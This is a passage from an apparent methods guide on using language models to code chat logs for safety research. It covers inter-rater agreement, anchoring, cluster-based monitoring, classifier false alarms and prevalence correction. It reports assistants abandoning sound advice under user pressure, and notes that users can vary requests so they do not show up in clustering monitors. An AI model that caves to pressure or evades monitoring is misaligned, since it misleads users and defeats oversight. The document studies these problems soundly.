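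Accuracy should be measured separately for each behaviour, because an overall figure can hide large differences between them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, used a model to apply 28 codes to 391,562 messages from people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. On 560 messages, kappa was 0.57 between the model and the researchers, almost as high as the 0.61 among the researchers. But when the researchers read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, they upheld 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and only 82 of 133 for violent ones.

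Accuracy can also differ between kinds of conversation. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a classifier judged whether users were collaborating with a model or giving it orders. Its agreement with the human majority (kappa) was 0.40 for messages about writing to other people and 0.20 for messages about making images. The researcher should check each main language and subject separately, with enough flagged conversations in each to compare them. Speakers of each language should label the original text, not a translation. Logs rarely record a user's age or background, so testing accuracy by group usually requires conversations donated by people who have given those details.

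*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), a study of when AI agents should interrupt their users, is a good example of how to report the results. Two people labelled the same 100 cases, and the study gives a 95% interval for every figure. The people agreed with each other 90% of the time (84% to 95%), with a kappa of 0.84, and the classifier agreed with them 91% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.85. For rare harms, the researcher should also report precision, recall, the full table of counts and how the cases were chosen. The report should also say whether the errors were mostly false positives or false negatives, which can matter as much as how many there were. When a GPT model labelled emotions in posts for *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of how QAnon beliefs damage relationships, 24 of its 27 disagreements with people were over emotions that only the model had labelled.

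## How model coding compares with human qualitative coding

Testing a classifier against human labels makes sense only if the people coded well. Social scientists have recently compared models with people, mostly on interviews and written answers. In deductive coding, where the coder works from a finished list of codes, the best models now do about as well as trained people. Results are more mixed when the coder has to find the codes in the data.

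### Applying a finished codebook

In *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of coding on one transcript, in which seven people with long-term health conditions discussed a proposed AI tool for encouraging physical activity. For the deductive part, a panel of three researchers wrote ten codes and decided which applied to each passage. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, QualiGPT (a set of prompts for ChatGPT) and two researchers who had not seen the panel's answers then coded the transcript.

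The models agreed with the panel on 93.5% of decisions, and the two researchers agreed with it on 92.7%. However, each code applied to only 7.8% of passages on average, so a program that never applied any code would have agreed with the panel on about 92%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was low for both groups, averaging 0.34. The models found only 30% of the places where the panel had applied a code, and the researchers found 34%.

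The averages hide large differences between codes. On a code about human and AI interactions in healthcare, kappa was 0.50 for the models and 0.11 for the people. On a code about patients helping to design the tool, it was 0.02 for the models and 0.15 for the people. Hill and colleagues observed that the models tended to do better on descriptive codes than on those that required inferences about how people related to one another. They also warn that the models may have done better than they would on a less familiar subject, because AI in healthcare is widely discussed.

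The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* describes a similar result on more difficult material. Llama 3, an open model, applied yes-or-no codes to interviews from suicide investigations with 84% accuracy. It processed 38 interviews in eight days, while the human analysis took four months. The researchers still recommended that experts review its work.

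Some of the apparent model errors in such tests are human coders' mistakes. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) attributed 66% of the model's false alarms and 74% of its misses on Reddit posts to human coders departing from a code's written definition. On a dataset about sustainability, the same problem explained 96% of the model's false alarms.

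### A blind comparison of people and models

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, the study of teachers' messages to an AI platform, Liu and colleagues tested human and model coding in the same way. The three human coders first trained together in three rounds, discussed borderline cases and wrote a shared protocol. The five models received the 72 codes with the human coders' definitions and coded one message at a time.

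A message could have several codes, so the main measure of agreement was Jaccard similarity:

J = (number of codes in both sets) / (number of codes in either set)

Suppose a teacher asks for a marking scheme for a history project. One coder chooses "Grading" and "Unit Planning", and another chooses "Grading" and "Learning Standards Alignment". They share one code out of three, so their Jaccard similarity (J) is 0.33. J averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model, so the models did worse by the usual standard.

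An education researcher with classroom experience, who had taken no part in the coding, then judged the results blind. In 555 of the 855 pairs of code sets, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The researcher clearly preferred one set in 515 of these, choosing the person's 265 times and the model's 250 times. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Share of clear preferences won against people |
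|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% |

The even split therefore averages good and poor models. The first three together won 55% of their comparisons with people, and the other two won 39%. A research team that picked a model for its price could easily get worse coding than its own staff would produce, but it might match its best coder if it tested several models first.

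The results for individual codes are stronger evidence against using agreement as a standard. The next table shows how often the expert approved of including a code that only one of the two sets contained.

| Code | Applied by a person | Applied by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Special education plans | 64% | 64% |
| English language skills | 30% | 61% |
| Inquiry and deep questions | 23% | 65% |
| Creating final assessments | 75% | 21% |
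| Using multimedia in teaching | 71% | 35% |

The human coders' agreement on English language skills (0.48) was close to their overall agreement, yet the expert thought they applied the code too rarely. People who train together can learn the same narrow reading of a definition, which raises their agreement. The models had the definitions but not the training, so part of the gap between 0.52 and 0.30 may reflect the human coders' shared habits rather than better coding.

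If two labellers studying whether assistants give in to users both count only cases in which the assistant apologises, they will agree closely, and a model that also detects quieter reversals will look inaccurate compared with them. Comparing labels can show a researcher which conversations are in dispute, but someone still has to decide which reading is better.

Liu and colleagues accept that another expert might have sided with the human coders. Testing this would require a second expert and a measure of how much the two experts agree, so agreement would still matter. The first expert may also have favoured larger sets of codes. The three most successful models assigned between 1.64 and 2.10 codes per message, compared with 1.52 for the human coders, while GPT-4o assigned no code to 41% of messages.

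### Models that discuss their codes

Human teams often settle disagreements by talking, and researchers have tried the same with models. Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, set up two coders that both ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each coder decided whether a code was present, absent or undecidable in classroom dialogue, human rights judgments, interview answers about music, and medical abstracts. When they differed, they argued for up to three rounds. If they agreed, they wrote a new rule for similar cases, and afterwards both coded everything again.

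Kappa between the two coders was above 0.85 for every code, but accuracy varied much more. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect coding, averaged 0.68 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. As with repeated runs of one model, two copies can agree closely while making the same mistakes.

Kim and Mitchell also found that coding after the discussions was more accurate where the arguments had been longer and fewer had ended in agreement. They suggest that arguing over borderline cases clarifies what a code covers, but the correlation could have another explanation. When a code is easy to apply, the models may argue only about the truly ambiguous cases, which would produce both high accuracy and unresolved arguments. Isolating the effect of discussion would require a comparison with a second reading in which the models didn't talk. The transcripts give some reason to doubt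 that discussion clarified the codes, since the models seldom asked each other questions and sometimes repeated their earlier arguments almost word for word.

Liu and colleagues also cite two studies that favour checking over consensus. In a 2025 study by Borchers and others, covering more than 77,000 coding decisions, single models did as well as or better than groups seeking consensus. In a 2026 study by Ahtisham and others, models checked their own codes or each other's, and kappa rose by 58% compared with unchecked coding.

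Using several models can help even if they don't discuss their codes with each other. In Liu and colleagues' data, people had also applied a code in 12% of the cases where only one of the five models applied it to a message, and in 63% of the cases where all five did. A safety researcher could run models from different developers separately and have people read the conversations on which they disagree. If the models settled their disagreements first, people wouldn't see which conversations most need reading. But models can agree and still miss codes, since 32% of the codes that people applied were found by none of the five.

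### Finding codes in the data

In the inductive part of their study, Hill and colleagues had the panel develop 14 codes from the transcript, then scored each independent analysis from 1 to 5 on how well it matched them. The two people averaged 3.64 and 4.07. ChatGPT-5 averaged 4.07, QualiGPT 3.93 and Claude 3.64. Only ChatGPT-5 passed a statistical test for being at most half a point worse than the people. With only 14 codes, though, failing that test is weak evidence that a tool is worse than the people, and Claude's average equalled the lower of the two human averages.

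The human and model analyses differed in what they emphasised. When participants complained of impersonal care, the human coders recorded a lack of personal connection, while the models tended to record outdated systems and training. When one participant asked whether the tool could adapt to a condition that comes and goes, the models turned the question into a design requirement, which only one of the two human coders identified separately. A company improving a product might prefer the models' version, but it would learn less about what being ill was like.

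*Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model coding of 15 interviews about software engineers' well-being. Four experts judged the codes without knowing their source and preferred the models' codes 61% of the time. They also found that the models broke passages into needless fragments and missed meanings that the engineers had only implied. The comparison may have favoured the models. The researchers went through eight versions of the coding prompt, and the final one listed quality criteria much like those on the experts' scoring sheet, whereas the people had coded the interviews for an earlier study.

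Counting how many of a model's themes match human ones can make the model look more thorough than it is. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Tools With Human Coding* found that 13 of a model's 20 themes from Australian news and tweets about COVID-19 fully matched human themes and the other seven partly matched. These figures show that the model's themes were sensible, but not how many human themes it missed. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) compared the codes in both directions. Nearly all of the models' codes had a counterpart in the human scheme, but the person had written 65 detailed codes and the models only 22.

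Omissions also appeared in the project that produced the codebook for the blind comparison. As Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use*, models proposed labels for thousands of short excerpts, and researchers merged and defined them. When three people applied the codebook to 2,560 new messages, they had to add five codes. Some of these may reflect new uses of the platform rather than omissions, since the messages covered a full year. The codebook's origin also matters for the blind comparison, because a codebook that models helped to draft may contain distinctions that are easy for models to make.

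### Themes from interviews with disabled students

In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, Markelius, Dogan and colleagues (2026) asked whose meanings get lost in thematic analysis. They used interviews with 31 disabled university students who had tried a humanoid robot and a smart speaker as sources of support. A researcher with expertise in disability and education analysed the interviews in six phases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given a description of the study and its participants, separately followed the same six phases.

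The two sets of themes scored 0.23 on a measure where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings. The human theme "power dynamics", about whether students felt in control, was split fairly evenly across three of the model's themes. This score is hard to judge because there was no second human analysis for comparison, and two people working separately might also have produced quite different themes.

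Markelius and colleagues then examined individual codes, including these three.

| What the student said | Human code | Model code |
|---|---|---|
| Robots might have unintentional biases such as sexism, racism and ableism | Concern over ableism and other biases | Concern about AI bias and discrimination |
| The robot's constant hand movements felt overwhelming to someone with anxiety | Anxiety could be exacerbated | Excessive hand movement overwhelming for anxious users |
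| The robot seemed so lifelike that the student took time over a question, but it didn't let the student continue | Lifelike | Robot interrupts before user finishes speaking |

In the first case, the student named ableism (prejudice against disabled people), and the model replaced it with a general term. If a summariser did this to chat logs, complaints about ableism would end up in a large cluster about bias, and a researcher looking for harms to disabled users would miss them.

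The other two cases are less clear. Markelius and colleagues object that the model turned one student's anxiety into a claim about anxious users in general, but the human code also drops the first person and leaves out the hands. In the third case, the model's code is arguably closer to the student's complaint.

The researchers conclude that the model's departures from the human codes are systematic. The evidence is thin, since one researcher rated just six passages, knowing which code came from the model. These were the three passages where the human and model codes were most similar and the three where they were least similar, not a random selection. Still, the loss of "ableism" is a clear example of a fault that an average similarity score would miss, because that pair of codes scored as the most similar of the six.

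### Invented quotations and generic themes

The worst published results come from a test of Microsoft's Copilot in September 2024. Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, gave it five health datasets that researchers had already analysed and published. For each, a single prompt asked for a complete thematic analysis with supporting quotations. On average, 58% of Copilot's quotations did not exist in the data, and most of its material came from the first two or three pages. (The published human analyses were not spotless either. An average of 15% of their quotations did not appear in the datasets.)

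De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, blames much of this on the procedure. De Paoli repeated one of the five analyses, which covered interviews with parents who had traits of borderline personality disorder and with practitioners who support such parents. Copilot had produced no themes about the practitioners and had fabricated seven of its eight quotations. De Paoli gave GPT-4o one interview at a time and had it code, merge duplicates and form themes in separate steps. GPT-4o produced six themes about practitioners and picked out 20 of the quotations that the original researchers had used. The smaller steps probably helped, but De Paoli also used a different system, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the steps.

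The new themes were still rather general. The original researchers had described two ways parents coped, "façade" and "control", while GPT-4o's theme was "Coping Mechanisms and Strategies", which would fit almost any study of parents under stress. The original analysis also had a theme about trauma. GPT-4o produced one only when it analysed the two groups together rather than separately, so how the material was divided affected whether trauma appeared in the findings.

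Outright invention was much rarer in Hill and colleagues' study, which required an exact quotation and a passage number for every code. Of the 168 passages that the three systems cited, only two failed to support their codes. More often, in 14 cases, a model coded something a researcher had said, although the transcript labelled the speakers and the instructions excluded researchers. In a chat log, the same mistake would attribute the assistant's words to the user.

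The wording of instructions also affects how a model codes. Kim and Mitchell found that GPT-4o-mini coded less accurately when a code's definition was long or repeated similar words. Codes with long definitions are often difficult, but a statistical check suggested that difficulty did not explain the result. Salgado and colleagues add that a developer's standing instructions, which the researcher may not see, can affect how a model handles sensitive subjects. Someone coding conversations about self-harm might therefore get different codes from the same prompt in two products.

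### Anchoring on the model's first draft

A person reviewing the model's codes may not catch these faults, because people tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 online workers, who labelled excerpts from community discussions in New York and Boston on subjects such as vaccines and housing. Some of the workers also saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

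Workers who saw a model's suggested labels often adopted them, which significantly changed how often each label appeared. When Schroeder and colleagues graded the models against these labels, which the suggestions had influenced, the models scored significantly higher than they did against labels from unaided workers.

The workers had little chance of noticing this. In most comparisons, those who saw suggestions felt more confident, and they did no worse on simple comprehension questions. They did not save time. Labelling the New York excerpts took 54 seconds on average without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although workers spent some of the extra time rating the suggestions.

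Experienced researchers may resist the influence of a model's codes better than online workers do, but the codes can still affect them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), one of the two human coders had seen the model's codes before doing the main coding. That coder had read and coded a sample beforehand, but still became more alert to the category "Obedient" after seeing the model's codes. Kappa was 0.49 between the two human coders and 0.55 between human and model coding. Exposure to the model's codes may have raised the second figure.

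Human coders also anchor on each other's work. In Hill and colleagues' panel, one researcher coded the transcript and a second reviewed the result, with a kappa of 0.93 between them. The two researchers who started from an unmarked transcript reached only 0.25 and 0.42 against the panel's final version. Those two had not helped write the codes, which probably explains part of the gap, but reviewing someone's finished work also makes agreement more likely.

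### The objection from reflexive analysis

Some qualitative researchers have objections to model coding that they think better models and checks would not resolve. In 2025, 419 of them from 32 countries published an open letter, *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025). Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed reflexive thematic analysis, helped write it.

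In reflexive analysis, researchers interpret the data through their own experience, values and position in society, and examine how these affect what they see. The analysis depends on their subjectivity. A model has no life or social position to reflect on, so the letter's signatories conclude that it cannot do this kind of analysis, even if its themes look the same as a person's. They also object on grounds of social and environmental justice, including the harm to workers who filter toxic content for AI companies, as Glessmer (2026) reports. *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, a Times Higher Education opinion piece against the letter, quotes it as calling generative AI inappropriate in "all phases" of reflexive analysis.

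Several replies accept part of this argument. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the concerns about meaning, bias and the environment but does not think they justify rejecting every use. Greenhalgh distinguishes analysis led by AI from analysis led by a person who uses it, because what matters is who has authority over the interpretation. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, argue that total rejection misunderstands current practice and could stop methods from developing. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, point out that generative AI models vary, that many are open for scholars to configure, and that they can take account of context.

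De Paoli rejects the framing altogether and proposes testing whether a person and a model working together can produce results close enough to a human analyst's. This test would settle the matter only if the value of an analysis were in its results. For the signatories, much of the value comes from a researcher understanding the participants and being accountable for the interpretation, and a matching list of themes provides neither.

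The objection is therefore a strong reason not to hand a reflexive analysis over to a model, but a weaker reason to reject every use of a model in every phase. If researchers have a model find each passage that mentions a landlord and then read those passages themselves, they still do the interpreting, although the model's search affects which passages they see.

Much safety research aims to measure instead. This is "small q" research, in an older distinction that Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues use. It applies set procedures, unlike "Big Q" research such as reflexive analysis. The letter's argument gives no reason why a model couldn't code 100,000 conversations using a clear definition of giving in, provided that somebody tests how well it does so.

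The objection does apply when a safety study claims to know what a behaviour means to people. If a model names a cluster "Users rely on the assistant for companionship", a researcher with a definition and a tested classifier could estimate how common this is. But judging whether these users are comforted, ashamed or bored requires interpretation, and so does deciding whether their reliance is harmful. To make those judgements, a researcher who sees only cluster names would need to interview users or read conversations that people had agreed to share.

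Safety researchers who report rates can't also adopt Braun and Clarke's view that themes are neither correct nor incorrect, because reporting a rate means accepting that some answers are wrong.

### Dividing the work between people and models

In one common arrangement, the model proposes codes and a person revises them. In *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026), a researcher reread the source text line by line, deleted codes that departed from what participants meant, merged duplicates and added codes the model had missed. A second researcher then checked the codes against the text. This arrangement is attractive for large logs because models can propose codes for far more material than people could read. But anchoring on the model's codes is a serious risk, and a person who edits only the list of codes cannot see what it lacks.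 Liu, Sun and colleagues found their five extra codes because people coded new messages.

The second arrangement is for people to define the codes and a model to apply them. The deductive comparisons give this the most support, as long as researchers decide code by code. Liu and colleagues sorted 49 codes into four groups:

- Six that a model could apply with little or light review
- 16 that a model could apply if people checked its less confident answers
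- 12 on which the expert preferred the models
- 15 that needed people

These groupings are provisional. Each code typically had 18 comparisons, and an expert with no real preference would still favour the model in at least 12 of them about 12% of the time.

Researchers also need to test each model before using its confidence scores to decide which codes to check. Claude Opus 4.8's codes matched human codes 17% of the time at its lowest confidence and 83% at its highest. GPT-4o never reported a confidence above 0.9, so a rule to review every code at or below that level would send all of its codes to a person.

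In the third arrangement, people and models code the same material independently, then compare the results. Researchers in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) recommended ongoing comparison of this kind, partly because they feared becoming dependent on models. This arrangement protects best against anchoring, and the disagreements can show where human coders have drifted from a definition or a model has misread it. People have to code everything they compare, so in a large study they can do this only for a sample. Whoever settles the disagreements may also be biased if they know which answer came from the model.

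None of these studies randomly assigned research teams to the three arrangements, so the case for combining the arrangements is indirect. In the study of assistants that give in, two people could first read a few hundred public conversations and list the kinds of objection they find, before seeing any clusters. A model could separately propose kinds of objection from the full sample. The researchers would compare the two lists, write definitions and have a model apply them. People would independently code a sample of the conversations, and someone who didn't know the source of each label would judge the disagreements. That person might find that the labellers had all missed objections like the tenant's, which was a single remark about a friend.

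## From a cluster to a safety finding or a rate

A cluster named "Assistant abandons sound advice under user pressure" could lead a researcher to claim that assistants sometimes do this, or that they do it in a certain share of conversations. To support the first claim, someone has to confirm a few real cases. To support the second, the researcher also has to know how many cases the count missed and how many it wrongly included.

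### Following up a suspicious cluster

Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's clusters as leads, and Anthropic does not automatically act against accounts because of a cluster. A few authorised members of its Trust and Safety team, which enforces the company's rules, review suspicious clusters and can read flagged conversations. They use Clio runs with no minimum cluster size for this work.

Staff had to investigate the accounts that asked for search-engine keywords before concluding that they were working together, because a class of marketing students with the same homework might have produced a similar cluster. Staff also investigated the accounts that shared a complex prompt for explicit role-play. Anthropic removed these accounts because they were coordinated; it doesn't usually remove an account for one piece of explicit content. In a third case, Clio showed heavy traffic from several accounts,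 which turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

Several of these groups used formats that a search for repeated text would have missed, but Clio grouped their conversations by similarity of meaning.

The company also uses Clio when it expects trouble but doesn't know what kind. In October 2024 it released a model that could operate a computer. It then used Claude to pick out conversations in which the model was doing this, and Clio to cluster them. The Trust and Safety team used the results to adjust its safeguards and act against some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues give no details of the harms, so it is hard to judge how much the clusters added to what the company already expected.

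In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic was concerned about disinformation aimed at particular groups and the impersonation of candidates, among other things. Many of the clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the US political system. Staff marked some others for closer review. They often ran Clio again on a narrower set of conversations, then read a limited number and removed accounts where necessary. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaign work, such as producing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit.

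Anthropic's 2026 trial with outside groups also produced clusters that described violations of Anthropic's rules. Only the company could investigate those leads.

### Finding gaps in safety classifiers

Clusters can also show where an existing classifier fails. For every cluster in a random sample, Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's average rating on Clio's five-point scale of concern with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71.

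The most useful clusters were those where the classifiers and the ratings disagreed. The classifiers were probably raising false alarms in clusters that they flagged often but that had low ratings. These included advice on CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. CVs contain many personal details, so a request for help with one may resemble an attempt to track somebody. If a cluster had high ratings but few flags, the classifiers were probably missing conversations they should have flagged. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

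A developer can learn more about what to fix from a cluster of missed translations than from a single missed conversation. However, Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as correct in this comparison, so it would not reveal a harm that both Claude and the classifiers overlook. Averages can also hide disagreement. If each method flagged 30 of the 100 conversations in a cluster, with no overlap, the averages would match even though the methods disagreed about 60 conversations.

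The 31% also doesn't measure how often the safeguards failed, because some of the unflagged role-play may have been within the rules, and Claude may have refused some of the requests that broke them.

### What a search by cluster misses

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Suppose one person in a sample of 100,000 asks how to poison a relative without leaving traces. K-means assigns every summary to a cluster, so it might group this one with 300 questions about the safe use of household chemicals. The cluster's name would describe those 300 questions, not the poisoning request. A classifier that reads each conversation separately has a much better chance of finding the request.

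The lack of a cluster is weak evidence that a harm is absent. The summariser may have missed the harm, the cases may be scattered, or people who know how the system works may have varied their requests to avoid forming a group. A researcher who finds no cluster about poisoning can say only that this search did not reveal a common pattern.

### Why the size of a cluster is a poor estimate

The tenant's cluster had 601 members in a sample of 100,000, which looks like a rate of 0.6%. Suppose somebody read the whole sample and found that the assistant had wrongly given in to the user in only 350 of the 601 conversations. In the rest, the user had quoted their lease correctly or pointed out a real mistake. Suppose they also found 800 more cases of wrongly giving in, spread over clusters about medicine, tax and programming. The true rate would then be 1.15%, almost twice the estimate, even though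 over 40% of the cluster didn't belong in the count.

These two mistakes bias the rate in opposite directions, but they don't necessarily cancel out. The rate also depends on settings unrelated to users, such as the number of clusters. Doubling that number might split the 601 into groups of 330 and 271, and a researcher who noticed only the larger group would report a rate of 0.33%. Anthropic warns that a difference in size between two clusters may reflect randomness in the model's output rather than a real difference in prevalence.

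A classifier avoids the problem of shifting borders because researchers define its categories in advance. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) used classifiers to sort messages into fixed categories, for example by topic, by what the user wanted and by whether the message was about work. The most detailed list had 333 categories of work activity. Because the categories stay the same, researchers can compare one month with another and check the classifiers' labels against labels assigned by people.

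However, classifiers count only what someone has listed. None of those questions covered whether ChatGPT gave in to the user, so the study could not have detected this. This is why Anthropic recommends using clusters alongside classifiers.

### Counting rare behaviour

Even with a fixed definition, the classifier makes mistakes, and these matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 76 of 100,000 conversations are true cases, the rate that *Who's in Charge?* reported for severe reality distortion potential. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90% of the true cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. These error rates are invented and describe a very good classifier.

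| | True case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 68 | 100 | 168 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 99,824 | 99,832 |
| Total | 76 | 99,924 | 100,000 |

The classifier labels 99.9% of the conversations correctly, but only 41% of those it flags are true cases. The apparent rate is 168 in 100,000, or 2.2 times the true rate. If the behaviour were a hundred times as common, about 92 of the some 6,900 conversations flagged by the same classifier would be false alarms, too few to matter.

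False alarms also make a change in the number of true cases look proportionally smaller. If true cases doubled from 76 to 152, flagged conversations would rise by only 41%, from 168 to about 237.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect medical test to estimate how many people have a disease. The apparent rate is made up of the true cases that the test catches and the healthy people it wrongly flags:

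apparent rate = (true rate × share of cases caught) + ((1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true rate = (apparent rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of cases caught − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.00168 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or about 0.00076, which recovers the 76 cases.

The formula works well if the researcher knows the error rates, and for rare behaviour they must know the false-alarm rate very precisely. The table shows the formula's results for the same 168 flagged conversations under different assumptions.

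| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 131 |
| 0.10% | 76 |
| 0.15% | 20 |
| 0.20% | Less than zero |

A negative answer means the assumed false-alarm rate would produce more false alarms than there are flagged conversations. The share of cases the classifier catches matters much less. If it caught 80% instead of 90%, the corrected number would be 85.

Few validation studies could measure a false-alarm rate this small precisely. If the classifier wrongly flagged ten of 10,000 conversations that people had read and judged not to be cases, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%, and the corrected number anywhere from zero to about 130. The error rates also have to come from conversations like those in the sample. A false-alarm rate measured on programming questions would be little use for conversations about relationships,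 where far more of the text resembles the behaviour.

Reading the flagged conversations themselves is usually better. There are only 168, and reading them all would show that 68 are true cases, even if the classifier's false-alarm rate were unknown. The eight cases the classifier missed would still be hard to find among the 99,832 unflagged conversations.

### Errors that differ between groups

Safety researchers often want to compare rates, for example between languages, subjects or versions of a model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of labelling error that affect such comparisons. Random errors mainly make real differences look smaller and results less certain. Systematic errors push results in one direction and can make differences appear where none exist.

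Suppose an assistant gives in to users in 2% of both English and Japanese conversations, and a classifier catches 90% of these cases in each language. It wrongly flags 1% of the other English conversations but 3% of the other Japanese ones, perhaps because it misclassifies polite acknowledgements as giving in. The apparent rates would be 2.8% in English and 4.7% in Japanese. The researcher would wrongly report that the assistant gives in about 70% more often in Japanese, and a larger sample would only make them more confident. This would happen even though the classifier is about 97% accurate in Japanese.

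*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) reports errors of this kind in real data. The data were 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of them, question by question. The researchers tested ChatGPT and two versions of the open model Llama 2 on 19 of the codes. Each prompt contained a detailed definition and four worked examples, and the model had to explain its reasoning before choosing a label.

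All three models applied most codes too often, but they overused some more than others. Secular aspirations, such as wanting a child to live with dignity, were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as common in ChatGPT's. Someone reading ChatGPT's results would have greatly overestimated how secular these parents' hopes were.

Ashwin and colleagues then tested, for each code, whether speakers' characteristics, such as refugee status, education, income and their child's sex, predicted the model's mistakes. They did for many of the codes. These mistakes could greatly affect the conclusions. According to the sociologists' coding, refugees were more likely than their hosts to express low educational ambitions for their children. ChatGPT's coding showed no significant difference, and the estimate was in the opposite direction. ChatGPT's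 coding also suggested that parents had lower ambitions for sons, which the sociologists' coding did not support.

The researchers also trained small, specialised models on the sociologists' codes. These models were right 97% of the time, compared with 91% for ChatGPT, and their errors were related to the speakers' characteristics for only one code in 19, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. Ashwin and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who has collected enough expert coding to check a language model for bias might do better to train a small model on it.

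The language models in that test are now old, and they were given text machine-translated from Bengali about a community that probably rarely appears in their training data. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao's 2025 journal version added Llama 3 and still concluded that such models can introduce bias. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but most of those mistakes could still affect one group. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can badly bias a result if its errors correlate with what the researcher is comparing.

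A safety researcher can run a similar test on a sample of conversations that people have labelled. The researcher subtracts the human label from the classifier's label for each conversation, then checks whether the average error differs by language, subject or length. If it does, comparisons between those groups may be wrong, even if overall accuracy is high.

### How the choice of model and prompt changes the conclusion

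Different models make different mistakes. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that even the leading models persistently disagree with one another, and shows that a study's estimates can change depending on which model labels its data.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They wrote 2,361 hypotheses to test with the labels, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. Eighteen models labelled the texts, with five to seven prompts per task. For each hypothesis, the researchers compared the model's labels with human labels to see if both led to the same conclusion about whether two groups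 differed significantly.

| Source of labels | Found a difference that human labels did not show | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Labels chosen at random | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and those where they did not. The first column is the most worrying, because GPT-4o produced false differences about three times as often as random labels did. Random labels rarely produce them because their errors are unrelated to the groups, so GPT-4o's higher rate suggests that its errors were related to the groups, as they were in the refugee interviews.

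Part of the 31% comes from how Baumann and colleagues defined a wrong conclusion. They used the usual threshold for statistical significance, a p-value of 0.05. If the human labels gave 0.04 and the model's labels gave 0.06, they counted an error, though the two results are practically the same. The error rate was highest near the threshold, at close to 70%, but errors also occurred well away from it. The models they tested were weaker than today's best, and the larger ones did better, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

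High accuracy reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not remove it. On one task, a model scored 0.93 out of 1 on F1, a measure of accuracy, and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Agreement among the human coders did not predict this risk. Baumann and colleagues also found no style of prompt that removed it. On average, adding detail or examples to a prompt made little difference, though particular wordings could still change a particular result.

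A researcher who wants a certain answer can often find a model and prompt that produce it. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. Readers of the finished paper could not tell that the author had tried other combinations. A company that reports how often its own assistant gives in to users has an interest in the answer, and even an honest team may stop adjusting its prompt once the results look reasonable.

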